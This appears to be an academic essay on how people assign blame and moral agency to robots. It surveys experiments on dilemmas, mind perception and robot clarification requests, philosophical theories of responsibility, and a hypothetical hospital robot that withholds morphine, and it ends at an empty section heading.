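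Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about norms in the mine dilemma. The share who considered it permissible to redirect the train was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people thought the robot should redirect it (78.7% against 73.1%), but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The questions described the action as directing the train toward the single miner. Similar wording had removed the blame asymmetry in Malle and Scheutz's experiment, so it might have hidden a difference in norms here too. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Komatsu and colleagues mention replications by Scheutz and Malle in which norms for humans and robots were also indistinguishable.

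Americans seem to apply roughly the same norm to both agents in this dilemma. In other situations, people hold robots to a different standard, which isn't always to save the most lives.

In the mine story, the choice is between acting and doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a paper from the University of Helsinki, reports eight experiments with 3,752 people that removed the option of doing nothing. A rescuer could save either one innocent accident victim or two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the marine version, in which the two culpable people were drunk. Participants thought it bad of the robot to save them, but they judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. A designer who concluded from the mine studies that people want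 robots to maximise the number of survivors would therefore build a rescue robot that people condemn in cases like these.

People can also expect a robot to decide by the number of lives saved without wanting it to. Bonnefon describes a 2025 study by Myers and Everett on artificial moral advisors, machines that tell people what they ought to do. Participants expected these machines to have utilitarian values and were reluctant to take moral advice from them. Even when they agreed with a piece of advice, they expected to disagree with the machine in future. Chen and Xie cite another case, in which people judged how an agent should distribute scarce resources. They were more likely to think fairness should come before total welfare when the agent was an AI than when it was a human.

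According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision from a machine, even when the circumstances and consequences are identical. This resembles Ho's view that a person may sometimes interfere with someone for their own good where a robot may not. Yet people accept it when either a human or a machine nurse disobeys an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. Withholding morphine also overrides what the patient wants, though it isn't the same as forcing a drug on someone, so refusing it may look worse coming from the robot.

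### From harm to blame

If people apply the same norm to a repairman and a robot and still blame them differently, the difference must arise somewhere between the norm and the blame. Malle's path model describes what happens there. It treats blame as the result of a series of questions, each of which depends on the answers before it:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, nobody is to blame.
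3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons, and do they justify what it did?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have?

The mine story states that the agent *decides*, which settles question 3, so blame depends mostly on question 4. People can easily imagine that a repairman froze because he could not bring himself to kill a colleague, and most readers feel some sympathy with that. It is harder to imagine a robot's reasons for leaving the switch alone, and harder still to excuse the robot because it was horrified at what it would have to do. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that this is why people blame the robot more for refraining. Chen and Xie likewise summarise Malle's studies as showing that humans receive a degree of "empathic mitigation" that robots do not.

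Komatsu and colleagues tried to isolate this step by looking only at participants who had said that the agent was permitted to intervene and then learned that it had refrained. In both countries, these participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, which is the clearest version of the asymmetry in the data. But the researchers assume that people who think an action is permitted will see refraining as a violation. That doesn't follow, because someone can think it permissible to kill one person to save four and also permissible not to.

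The model also helps explain why some people refuse to blame a robot. Blaming an agent for something it did on purpose assumes that it can weigh conflicting reasons and make its own choice. Participants who deny this write that the robot has no moral compass, no emotions or no conscious thought, or that it only follows its program, and many of them blame the programmers. Judging what an agent is permitted to do assumes only that it can follow a norm. Accordingly, only 7.1% of the people who judged a robot in Komatsu's first experiment rejected it as a moral agent when explaining what it was permitted to do, while 15.4% did so when explaining their blame.

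#### Two kinds of mind

Psychologists who study mind perception usually distinguish two dimensions of the mind people think a robot has. *Agency* covers capacities such as planning, memory and self-control, and *experience* covers feelings such as fear, pain and pleasure. The Americans in Malle and Scheutz's third experiment attributed moderate agency but hardly any experience to robots.

Together with the path model, this may explain why robots can be easy to blame and hard to excuse. Many people think robots have enough agency to have intentions and reasons, but the excuses we make for each other, such as panic, exhaustion or pity, mostly depend on experience. If so, relatives would blame the bedside robot more than a nurse for waiting all night for the doctor's approval, because they can imagine the nurse's fear of stopping the patient's breathing. None of these studies tested that prediction.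 It also doesn't account for the possibility that someone who thinks a robot can feel might expect more compassion from it.

Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that in real moral transgressions involving AI, people who perceive more of a mind in the AI blame it more. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found in nine studies that people did not want machines to make morally relevant driving, legal, medical or military decisions, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. The medication findings do not fit a general aversion, which should apply to every decision a machine makes. People who reject forced medication by a machine nurse but accept its disobedience must care about what it decides as well as what kind of mind it has.

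Perceived mind also doesn't explain the differences between Japan and the United States. Japanese participants attributed more agency and more experience to robots than Americans did, and they were less likely to reject robots as targets of blame. But Komatsu and colleagues found that the ratings of mind did not predict the cultural differences in rejection or in norms.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) breaks blame down into more basic judgments, including what an agent knew and wanted, and compares people, corporations and artificial agents. In the path model, knowledge matters because an agent that knew of a risk and went ahead has fewer excuses than one that didn't know. People who accept that a robot "knew" have therefore already granted much of what blame requires. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the United States, Japan and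 Germany, lists Stuart and Kneer among the researchers who found as much blame for artificial agents as for humans, or more. Other researchers found less blame for artificial agents. When Shank and DeSanti used real cases of AI systems breaking moral norms, people judged the AI less harshly than they judged humans.

Some of this conflict may come from the stories the studies used. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which an agent either followed or broke a norm. Participants blamed the norm-breakers more, and it made no difference whether the agent was human or machine. When an agent has plainly broken a norm, people may have little reason to ask why it did so. In a dilemma, there is an objection to every option, so the agent's reasons matter more, and people find robots harder to understand in these cases.

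### What a blame rating measures

In the mine story, the robot "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do. These words attribute a mind to the robot before participants judge it. Seven experiments in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) suggest that such wording strongly affects how people assign responsibility. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those terms and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. Participants saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones and were readier to praise than to blame, for robots and humans alike. The researchers suggest that people default to a charitable explanation unless the story points to a guilty state of mind. Because they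 changed both the description and the question, removing the mental terms may not account for the whole reversal.

A robot on a hospital ward has no narrator, but if it talks, it can describe its own actions. A robot that says "I have decided to wait for the doctor" presents itself as making a decision, much as the mine story presents its robot. Saying "the drug cabinet needs a doctor's approval" avoids this. The experiments did not test robots that describe their own actions, so how much the wording matters in practice is a guess.

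People's moral judgments of robots also depend on the type of question they are asked. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that people rely on an agent's mental states to different degrees when they judge wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character, and that this reliance changes under cognitive constraints. A relative who has been awake all night may therefore judge the robot differently from a volunteer with an online questionnaire and time to think. In Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, questions about whether the act was morally wrong never reliably produced the asymmetry, even when questions about blame did. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) suggest in their title that *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*. Of Chen and Xie's 1,002 participants, 89 said that the agent should do something they had also called impermissible.

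People's ratings of a robot's mental capacities can similarly differ from their answers about whether it has a mind. Koban and Banks examined how the two are related, using data from six studies with 967 people. A patient might agree that the robot remembers, plans and notices distress, but still answer "no" when asked whether it has a mind. The same patient could therefore seem credulous or sceptical if a questionnaire asked only one of these questions, depending on which one it was.

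People's ratings of a robot in a story don't show how they would treat a robot in front of them. Komatsu and colleagues note that about two-thirds of participants in the dilemma studies accept a robot as a target of blame, and that Kahn's laboratory study found about the same share. But the match could be a coincidence, because Kahn's figure counts anyone who assigned the robot some accountability in an interview, while the dilemma figure counts anyone who did not object to the question in writing. Kahn and colleagues also recorded whether students accused Robovie to its face, which a rating scale can't measure.

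*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* is one of the few experiments in which participants talked with a real robot about dilemmas that are more common than the life-or-death ones in other studies. This is closer to a social robot's everyday work, although hearing a robot discuss a decision is different from suffering the result.

### The people behind the robot

In some versions of the mine story, Chen and Xie added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The share of participants who thought the robot was permitted to redirect the train fell from 71.1% to 61.8% with this addition. In another version, 62.9% said the engineers were permitted to program it that way. Participants were also less likely to say the engineers should program the robot to redirect the train (65.3%) than to say the robot should redirect it when the story did not mention engineers (78.7%).

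Chen and Xie suggest that people expect more of programmers because programmers have time, resources and foresight, unlike someone who has to decide at the switch. This is plausible, and it means that a designer cannot infer the right rule for a robot from what people would accept of a person in the same situation. It also means that people might find a robot acceptable in a trial but less so once they read in a newspaper who wrote its rules.

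Blaming a robot more can mean blaming people less. In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* cites an earlier experiment on shared factory work in which people blamed a robot more, and themselves and others less, when it was more autonomous. This shift in blame could later affect who has to compensate the victim.

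Blame can also shift from machines to humans. Bonnefon describes work by Arnestad and colleagues on self-driving cars with a manual mode. People partly excused the car after a crash if the driver had the option of taking over, even when it was impossible to do so in time. Similarly, giving a hospital's night nurse an override button could lead people to blame her for the robot's mistakes, even those that happened too quickly for her to stop.

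People may blame a robot even if it only gives advice. Hanson, Starr and colleagues gave 555 people cases in which a human or robot advised someone on a moral decision. They found clear evidence that people blame an advisor much as they would if it had made the decision. So if the bedside robot recommends waiting and the nurse agrees, the family may well blame both.

### What to assume and what to test

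A designer can safely assume that many users will blame a robot that seems to have made a decision, whatever philosophers think of its inner life. But in the studies by Malle, Scheutz and Komatsu, between about 15% and 36% of participants refused to blame artificial agents, and many of them looked for someone at the company to blame instead. A hospital that uses such a robot should expect both reactions, sometimes within one family, and have a person ready to answer those who won't hold the robot responsible.

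The experiments support few assumptions about the details. They don't show that a friendly face will reduce blame, or that patients want a robot nurse to follow a utilitarian rule. Nor do they show how anyone reacts after living with a robot for a month. Before it goes on a ward, the designer would have to test the actual robot with its own body, voice and phrasing, under the conditions of its job:

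- Stage the refusal. Actors or volunteers can ask for a harmless stand-in for morphine while the robot fails to reach the doctor. Record what they say and do to the robot, and interview them afterwards.
- Compare the robot with a human nurse who makes the same decision in the same words, and with a locked cabinet that simply stays shut. Without the cabinet, ordinary frustration could pass for moral blame.
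- Ask separately what the robot should have done, how much blame it deserves, and whether people would trust it again. Let them answer that it isn't the kind of thing one can blame, and count those answers separately instead of recording them as zero.
- Vary the robot's explanation. One version can talk about its decision, and another can report the hospital's rule and name the person responsible for it.
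- Repeat the test after telling people who programmed the robot and why, since some families will find out.
- If hidden operators control the robot during early trials, repeat the test once it runs on its own software, with its real delays and mistakes.

The trial also has to be large enough. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, blame for a robot and for a human who refrained differed by about 0.36 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the hospital would need about 120 people in each group. If it had 40 participants, as in the Robovie study, and split them into two groups of 20, the difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the hospital to have the same chance of detecting it.

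## Whether being treated as a moral agent is enough to be one

Suppose the hospital runs its trial and most relatives blame the robot for leaving the patient in pain. They are treating it as a moral agent, but whether that makes it one depends on what sort of status moral agency is. A banknote is money only because people accept it as money, while a poisonous mushroom stays poisonous even if everyone thinks it is safe to eat. Philosophers who say that robots lack some inherent capacity think moral agency is more like being poisonous. Others think it is more like being money, or that it depends on how a robot behaves and not on anything hidden inside it.

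The comparison with money has awkward consequences. Courts in medieval Europe sometimes tried and executed pigs for killing children. If being treated as a moral agent were enough to be one, those pigs would have been moral agents, and the courts would have been right about them. A society that treated some of its members like cattle would also be right about them, because its refusal to hold them responsible would have ended their moral agency. Anyone who thinks that treatment matters has to allow that a whole community can be mistaken about who is a moral agent.

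### Resentment and the reactive attitudes

Much of this debate goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings such as gratitude, resentment, indignation and forgiveness, which respond to the good or ill will people show. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you would resent only the contempt. Strawson thought that holding people responsible largely means being open to such feelings about them and expecting them to meet certain demands. We do this without first establishing that they have free will. With very young children, we mostly suspend these attitudes and think instead about how to look after or train them.

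Philosophers disagree about whether being held responsible is what makes someone responsible. On an objective view, some fact about a person makes them responsible, and our feelings toward them are appropriate when they match that fact. On a subjective view, to be responsible is to be someone others hold responsible. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, treats these views as two ends of a continuum and doubts that many theorists are at either end.

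Actual blame and fitting blame can certainly come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* ties responsibility to the fitting kind: in general, someone is responsible if praise or blame would be *appropriate* given the moral results of what they chose to do. Imagine a woman who resents a colleague for missing an important meeting and then learns that he was unconscious in hospital. She really did resent him, but he was not a fitting target. The simplest argument from the family's anger to the robot's responsibility ignores this:

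1. People blame the robot.
2. Whatever people blame, they may fittingly blame.
3. Therefore people may fittingly blame the robot.

The case of the colleague shows that step 2 is false as stated. Anyone who wants to reach the conclusion, or something close to it, needs a better premise.

### Agency at a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the problem by separating moral agency from responsibility. They count something as an agent if it can do three things:

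- respond to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity)
- change its state without a stimulus (autonomy)
- change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability)

Whether a robot meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of observable features someone chooses to consider. A nurse who sees only patients' requests and the robot's responses may notice its rules changing as it adapts to the ward. An engineer who can also see the learning algorithm may find one fixed procedure. The robot is then adaptable, and therefore an agent, at the nurse's level but not at the engineer's.

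Morality is defined here as a threshold on what people observe. Suppose the ward records the hourly dose *d* and the minutes *m* that a patient spends in severe pain, and sets limits *D* and *M*. The robot is morally good if all its actions keep *d* ≤ *D* and *m* ≤ *M*, and evil if any action breaks a limit. If the threshold also requires a doctor to approve every dose, the robot faces a conflict on the night the connection fails. Waiting for approval eventually breaks the limit on pain, while giving the drug without it breaks the approval rule. The robot counts as evil either way, unless the people who set the threshold have already decided whether the pain limit or the approval rule matters more.

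This approach handles mistaken attributions well because the definition doesn't depend on what people think of the robot. If a family believed that a robot learned from them when it only played recordings, the robot would fail the test of adaptability, even if they were angry with it.

The definition is also broad. A thermostat that reacts to cold, switches itself on at six and learns its owner's habits arguably meets all three conditions, and it would be a morally good agent if it never let the baby's room get too cold. Floridi and Sanders accept that they have enlarged the class of moral agents and regard this as the main drawback of their approach. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* objects that they essentially reduce moral agents to systems viewed at one particular level. Other philosophers can use the method differently. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), for example,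 applies the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a claim made at a stated level is still true or false at that level, just as a railway map isn't wrong because it leaves out the hills. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't tell the hospital which level to use when a patient has come to harm.

Calling the robot a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense also doesn't settle whether the family's resentment is fitting. They explicitly allow for moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, and include animals among the possible examples. On their view, the hospital can say that the robot acted badly, and can repair or remove it, without saying that it is a fitting target of blame. Somebody else may still be responsible for the harm. But *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises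 the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer was no longer responsible for what it did. In that case, perhaps nobody would be responsible if the program weren't either.

### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that if appearances are good enough for judging people, they are good enough for judging robots. On what he calls the standard account, a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong, and both presuppose consciousness. But nobody has ever inspected another person's consciousness. We assume that our neighbours have minds because of how they look and behave, and we would seem mad if we kept asking for proof. A court likewise has to judge from outward signs whether a defendant acted freely. Coeckelbergh calls the agency and responsibility that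 people ascribe on the basis of appearances *virtual*. The following year, he applied the same argument to emotions, suggesting that robots which learned to appear emotional might have a place in moral life because human morality relies on such appearances too.

Coeckelbergh leaves open whether any robot really is a moral agent, and virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame and punishment. If a robot looks unhappy when someone scolds it, no further punishment is justified. He doubts that punishing robots even in this way would do much good, and worries that it would make society less humane. He also thought that the robots of 2009 did not appear to most people to be moral agents, and that users and designers should take the blame until some robot did.

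In a study three years later, about two-thirds of the students who lost a prize because of Robovie held it at least partly accountable. If the test is how robots appear to people, that result counts against his view of the robots of the time. He could answer that his test is stricter than a few points on an interview scale, because the robot would have to seem free, self-conscious and rational, and show moral sensitivity and imagination.

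Coeckelbergh allows for mistakes. He says that some reconstructions of what happened are more adequate than others, and that people should ascribe responsibility in proportion to the features a robot appears to have. Reconstructions could be judged against what the defendant was actually thinking, but then appearances are only evidence of that, and the inner capacity matters after all. They could instead be judged against how things would look after a longer and closer examination, but then a perfect imitation of a moral agent would be as good as a real one. Coeckelbergh is closer to the second view. He thinks we can stay agnostic about what goes on inside, because social life depends on how others appear to us, and a difference that never appeared in any encounter could not guide anyone's conduct.

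The idea that being treated as a moral agent is enough to be one doesn't describe courts very well. Suppose a court convicts a man of assault, and a sleep clinic later shows that he was sleepwalking. The judges would say that they had made a mistake about him, not that he was responsible until the clinic's report arrived.

People who blame robots also seem to rely on beliefs about what robots are like. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart gave 347 Americans a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, but uses it anyway. In one version, Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health. In another, it also has concepts of pollution and human health, and can form and test hypotheses about what people think. In a third, it has all of this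 and something like emotions. Participants blamed the first Jarvis much less than the other two, although all three did the same thing. Adding emotions made no significant difference to how much they blamed it.

*Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) describes a Dutch survey with a similar lesson for moral patients. Whether people want to grant robots rights depends largely on the cognitive and emotional capacities they believe robots have or will have, and those beliefs can be false. The same editorial mentions an experiment by Edwards and Edwards in which participants attributed a robot's behaviour to its underlying attitudes even when the behaviour was coerced. A family that makes this error about the bedside robot has misread it, and would probably say so if they found out.

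### From kindness to blame

The philosopher John Danaher also starts from our ignorance of other minds, but he turns it into a rule for how to treat robots. As Smids (2020) explains in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, the rule is that if a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to a being that people agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status. On this view, a robot that consistently behaves like a mouse deserves whatever consideration a mouse deserves. Danaher can accept that sentience is what ultimately matters, because he claims that behaviour, in a broad sense that includes observable brain activity, is our main or only evidence of it.

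Danaher uses "moral status" to mean the status of a moral patient. Extending his theory to moral agents requires the further premise that behaving like a responsible adult is as good a reason to blame something as behaving like an animal in pain is to treat it kindly.

One reason to doubt this premise is that kindness and blame carry different risks. If we treat a robot as sentient and it isn't, we waste care on it. Smids points out that the waste could be serious, since somebody might risk their life to save a machine. But treating a sentient robot as if it felt nothing would be cruel, so there is at least some case for erring on the side of kindness. With blame, neither mistake is as safe. If the family wrongly blame the robot, they may overlook the person who ought to answer to them.

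The robot would also have to meet a higher standard. A robot can match a mouse with quite simple behaviour. To match a responsible adult, it would have to explain itself, argue about whether a criticism was fair, and change its behaviour after accepting one. A robot that only decides about morphine would fall far short of this standard.

Smids objects to the theory even for moral patients. He imagines a robot animal that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. No real animal behaves like this, so we have nothing to compare it with, yet it might be just as sentient as a robot dog with the same processing. Smids concludes that behaviour matters because we infer the best explanation of it. But the best explanation also depends on other facts, including how the robot came to be built and what its designers intended. If a robot apologises to the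 patient and an engineer remembers writing the apology, the engineer's work explains it better than remorse does.

Danaher answers that nobody can directly observe the properties that give another being moral status, and that we could not identify or protect it in practice without relying on behaviour. This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty about robots, but it doesn't explain why the hospital should ignore the design documents when it has them.

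### Conforming to norms

Gogoshin agrees that we can judge each other only by what we observe, but she doesn't conclude that whatever looks responsible is responsible. She takes responsible agency to require what we can detect and encourage in people through praise and blame.

In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. If the man turns up next time, he may have learned that promises matter, or only that his friend is unpleasant when let down. The friend can't tell which, and probably won't ask, because people seldom question someone's reasons for doing the right thing. Gogoshin concludes that blame works directly on behaviour and only indirectly on reasons, and that through blame and praise "we are programming one another".

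For Gogoshin, then, people are responsible if they can reliably behave as moral norms require. Human beings acquire this capacity partly because disapproval hurts and approval is pleasant. A robot could get it from its designers and would not need to feel either. Gogoshin supports this low standard with another of Strawson's ideas, that morality at its most basic is the observance of rules that any society needs in order to exist. She distinguishes this capacity from moral autonomy, which means acting for moral reasons themselves. She values autonomy but thinks many people we hold responsible do not have it.

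On this theory, being treated as a moral agent is not enough to be one. A robot that can reliably follow norms is responsible even if nobody blames it, and if everyone on the ward blames a robot that can't, they are mistaken about it.

Whether it is fitting to blame the robot is harder to settle. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* questions whether we understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. Gogoshin discusses the philosopher Coleen Macnamara's view that blame calls for the person blamed to feel guilt and express it by making amends. A robot might offer compensation, but it would not feel guilty, and the family could hardly forgive it for something it did not regret. Gogoshin calls the result a "blame vacuum".

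She has two main replies. The first relies on the philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between being responsible and being someone it is appropriate to actively blame. A dying man may be responsible for an old betrayal even though it would be wrong to reproach him now. The robot might likewise be responsible even if nobody should ever reproach it.

But the dying man's circumstances protect him from reproach, which would have been appropriate ten years earlier. If no one could ever appropriately reproach the robot, it is less clear what calling it responsible adds. Gogoshin can point to forward-looking duties. Designers could make the robot learn from disapproval, and people could require it to repair harm, perhaps at greater risk than they would ask of a human.

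Her other reply is that many people also fail to give their victims what blame is supposed to secure, for example because of addiction, mental disorder or extreme poverty, yet we do not expel them from the moral community. She proposes institutions that would stand in for such people, help them meet their obligations and give their victims some recourse. These institutions could do the same for robots. The comparison helps with compensation, but a person with an addiction may later recover and feel remorse, and there is no reason to expect this of the robots she describes.

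A more basic worry concerns Gogoshin's claim that praise and blame reflect only behaviour. The people who read about Jarvis assigned different amounts of blame for identical behaviour, depending on what they thought it understood. They may often misjudge this, but their blame is still meant to reflect it. Gogoshin accepts that people care about motives and look into them more closely after a wrong. She thinks our practices can't distinguish motives well enough to make them a condition of responsibility, and that a stricter condition would probably exclude many existing members of the moral community.

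Her condition also has the strange result that a robot which fails often enough is not responsible for its failures. A robot that leaves a patient in pain one night in a thousand is responsible for that night, because it has the capacity to do better, but one that does so every third night lacks the capacity and is not responsible at all. Gogoshin accepts the same result for humans, saying that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity even though we treat them as responsible. This seems right for a robot, since the hospital should send it back and talk to the manufacturer, but it is harder to accept for a habitual swindler.

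### Responsibility in parts

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), the paper that Tigard's later article clarifies, borrows a theory of responsibility from the philosopher David Shoemaker. As Gogoshin summarises it, responsibility has three aspects, and an agent can have one without the others. An act is *attributable* to an agent if it reflects the agent's character. The agent is *answerable* for the act if it reflects the agent's judgment about what to do, and *accountable* for the act if it reflects the agent's regard for other people, or lack of it.

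Under this scheme, the bedside robot may be responsible in some ways but not others. If it weighed the pain against the missing approval and can explain how, the family can ask for its reasons and dispute them, so it may be answerable. If it puts procedure before comfort night after night, they might call it rigid and mean something close to a judgment of character. But if it has no regard for anyone, it is not a fitting target for their demand that it should have cared. The scheme usefully separates reactions that a single rating of blame would combine.

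The community matters here because Shoemaker's theory describes how people respond to each other. Tigard grants that AI is too different from us in kind to have the same sorts of responsibility. But he thinks that we find responsibility primarily in our moral communities and the relationships that tie us together, and that these communities now include artificial agents. In support, he cites the remark that once a jury has found someone guilty, that person "is (and thus was) guilty".

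The remark is true of legal status, since the verdict entitles the prison to hold the defendant. But juries sometimes convict innocent people, and appeal courts overturn those verdicts because the defendants did not commit the crime. If a family's blame is like a verdict, it could determine how they treat the robot afterwards without making them right about it.

Tigard does not have to deny this, because he thinks the plausible positions combine the objective and subjective views. On a combined view, the community's response matters, but only where the agent has some feature for it to respond to. This fills the gap between actual and fitting blame better than either view could alone. But someone then has to check whether the robot has the feature, and Gogoshin doubts that our practices are sensitive enough to do so. She thinks Shoemaker overestimates how finely they discriminate.

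### Changing the face

Suppose the hospital removes the robot's head over a weekend and replaces its warm voice with printed messages, but leaves its software, sensors and arms the same. On Monday, the robot refuses a dose exactly as it would have done on Friday, but the relatives telephone the manufacturer instead of blaming the robot. If being treated as a moral agent were enough to be one, the robot would have stopped being a moral agent over the weekend, even though it still makes decisions in the same way. Attaching the head to a much simpler machine, such as a vending machine, could presumably make that machine a moral agent.

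According to HealthExec, Bigman and colleagues warn that large firms and governments could deflect blame for a technology's mistakes onto the machines themselves. If treating a machine as a moral agent were enough to make it one, this would not be deflection, because the machine would really be responsible.

Every one of these proposals avoids that result to some extent, because each requires more of the robot than that people blame it.

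| Proposal | Would the weekend's changes matter? | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Only if the face and voice are among the features someone has chosen to observe | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability |
| Coeckelbergh | Yes, though conduct is part of appearance too | A convincing performance of freedom, self-consciousness, rationality and moral sensitivity |
| Danaher's theory, extended to agents | Slightly, since tone of voice is behaviour but a face is not | Conduct roughly equivalent to that of a responsible adult |
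| Gogoshin | No | The capacity to meet the moral norms of its role reliably |
| Tigard | They could change how the community responds, but not what there is to respond to | Something like character, judgment or regard for others |

Coeckelbergh's view is the most vulnerable here, because he says that we can give robots whatever mask we want and that designers need to produce only the appearance of moral agency. His best defence is that a convincing appearance takes more than a mask. He compares moral life to the theatre, and an actor who cannot act will not convince anyone for long, even in a fine costume. A bedside robot with a kind face and one recorded sentence would stop seeming like a moral agent after a few questions. To keep seeming like one to many families, in situations its designers had not planned for, it would need some way to work out what a decent nurse might do and say. That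 comes close to having moral judgment, at least in the sense that doesn't require consciousness. But a robot that meets each visitor for only two minutes could seem like a moral agent with far less, which is a problem for his view.

Gogoshin escapes the objection altogether, but her condition is demanding in a different way. A locked drug cabinet never breaks the rule about approval, but people expect more of a nurse than following that rule. They also expect a nurse to relieve pain, tell the truth and listen to what the patient wants. A robot in that role has to recognise which of these norms apply on a particular night and what to do when they conflict, which involves assessing actions as permitted, required or wrong. So even on her account, a robot that people treat as a moral agent still needs the capacity to respond to norms. She says it is beyond her expertise to settle whether engineers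 can program such norms or robots can learn them, though she sees some grounds for optimism.

Gogoshin also describes an argument by the philosopher Christian List that reaches a similar requirement without starting from praise and blame. List holds that an entity is responsible if it can make normative judgments about its choices and respond to them correctly, get the information it needs to make those judgments, and control what it does. He thinks a company can meet the first condition through an ethics committee or a compliance department, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet it too.

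A designer could avoid most of these demands by giving the robot a smaller role, with norms that engineers can rank in advance. The robot might count tablets, report the patient's pain and call a nurse. On Gogoshin's account, it could still be responsible for doing those things reliably, but someone else would decide the dose.

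## What goes wrong when people take a robot for a moral agent and it cannot judge

Even a robot that only counts tablets and calls a nurse has to talk to people, and they may take what it says as a sign of what is acceptable on the ward. Being treated as a moral agent may not make the robot one, but it can still change how people behave around it. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, conclude that such robots need moral competence for this reason. Their argument goes roughly like this:

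1. People see a robot that talks as a social agent and a moral agent, whether or not it is either.
2. Moral norms change over time, and the members of a community create, pass on and enforce them.
3. People will therefore treat the robot as a member of their community, and what it says and does will influence the norms they apply.
4. A robot that cannot judge what is wrong, or that gives a false impression of its judgment, will sometimes influence them for the worse.
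5. So a robot that talks needs moral competence in what it says as well as in what it does.

A robot that talks has more of this kind of influence than other machines because it can tell people what they ought to do. If every self-driving car kept the same distance from the car in front, human drivers might start to copy them, but only incidentally.

Someone who is certain that robots are not moral agents can still accept this argument, because it is about how people react. The third step is the weakest. People adopt each other's standards partly because they care what others think of them, and they may not care what a robot thinks, so researchers have to test whether people follow a robot's lead.

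### A question that sounds like agreement

Suppose a visitor tired of the beeping at a patient's bedside tells a robot to switch off the alarm. There are two alarms, so the robot asks, "The heart alarm or the oxygen alarm?" If a nurse asked this, the visitor would assume she was about to switch one of them off, but the robot may be programmed never to touch either.

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain how this happens in DIARC, a software architecture for robots that can both reason about forbidden actions and ask for clarification. Before they changed it, DIARC handled a spoken request in this order:

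1. It turned the speech into text, and the text into a logical formula.
2. It worked out what the speaker wanted. "Can you get the ball?" is normally a request for the ball, even though it is phrased as a question about ability.
3. It looked for the object or person that each phrase referred to.
4. If several fitted equally well, it asked which one the speaker meant.
5. Once only one meaning was left, it checked whether the action was forbidden.

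The robot did its moral check last, so it could ask a clarifying question and then refuse whatever the answer was. Listeners don't expect this because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, people in conversation assume that others say what is relevant and ask for no more information than they need. A robot that was going to refuse anyway would have no use for the answer, so the listener concludes that it is willing to do at least one of the things it mentioned. A later refusal doesn't fully correct this impression. If someone tells the robot to punch "the student" and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob, its refusal to punch Alice leaves open whether it would punch Bob.

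### Whether the question weakens people's norms

Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, asked 60 Americans to imagine a robot standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of them, and how permissible the robot would think it was. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer", and the robot asking whether they meant the one on the left or the right. A control group imagined the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Everyone then gave both ratings again.

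*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports the next experiment, in which 58 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the video, someone asks Pepper either to knock over a computer or, in the control group's version, to inspect one, and Pepper asks which computer they mean. Beforehand, participants thought it clearly wrong for the robot to knock over a computer, rating how permissible it was at about 2 on average. After the video, these ratings rose more in the "knock over" group than in the control group. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is usually considered large, though with 29 people in each group it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6. Participants' ratings of what the robot itself would think permissible shifted by about the same amount.

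The robot's question may not have caused the shift, because the groups also heard different requests. Someone who hears a colleague tell a robot to knock over a computer may assume, before the robot says anything, that the computer is broken. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this possibility. They also don't know what participants inferred from the exchange. Participants who concluded that the computers were worthless may still have been as opposed as ever to damaging valuable equipment.

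### Checking before asking

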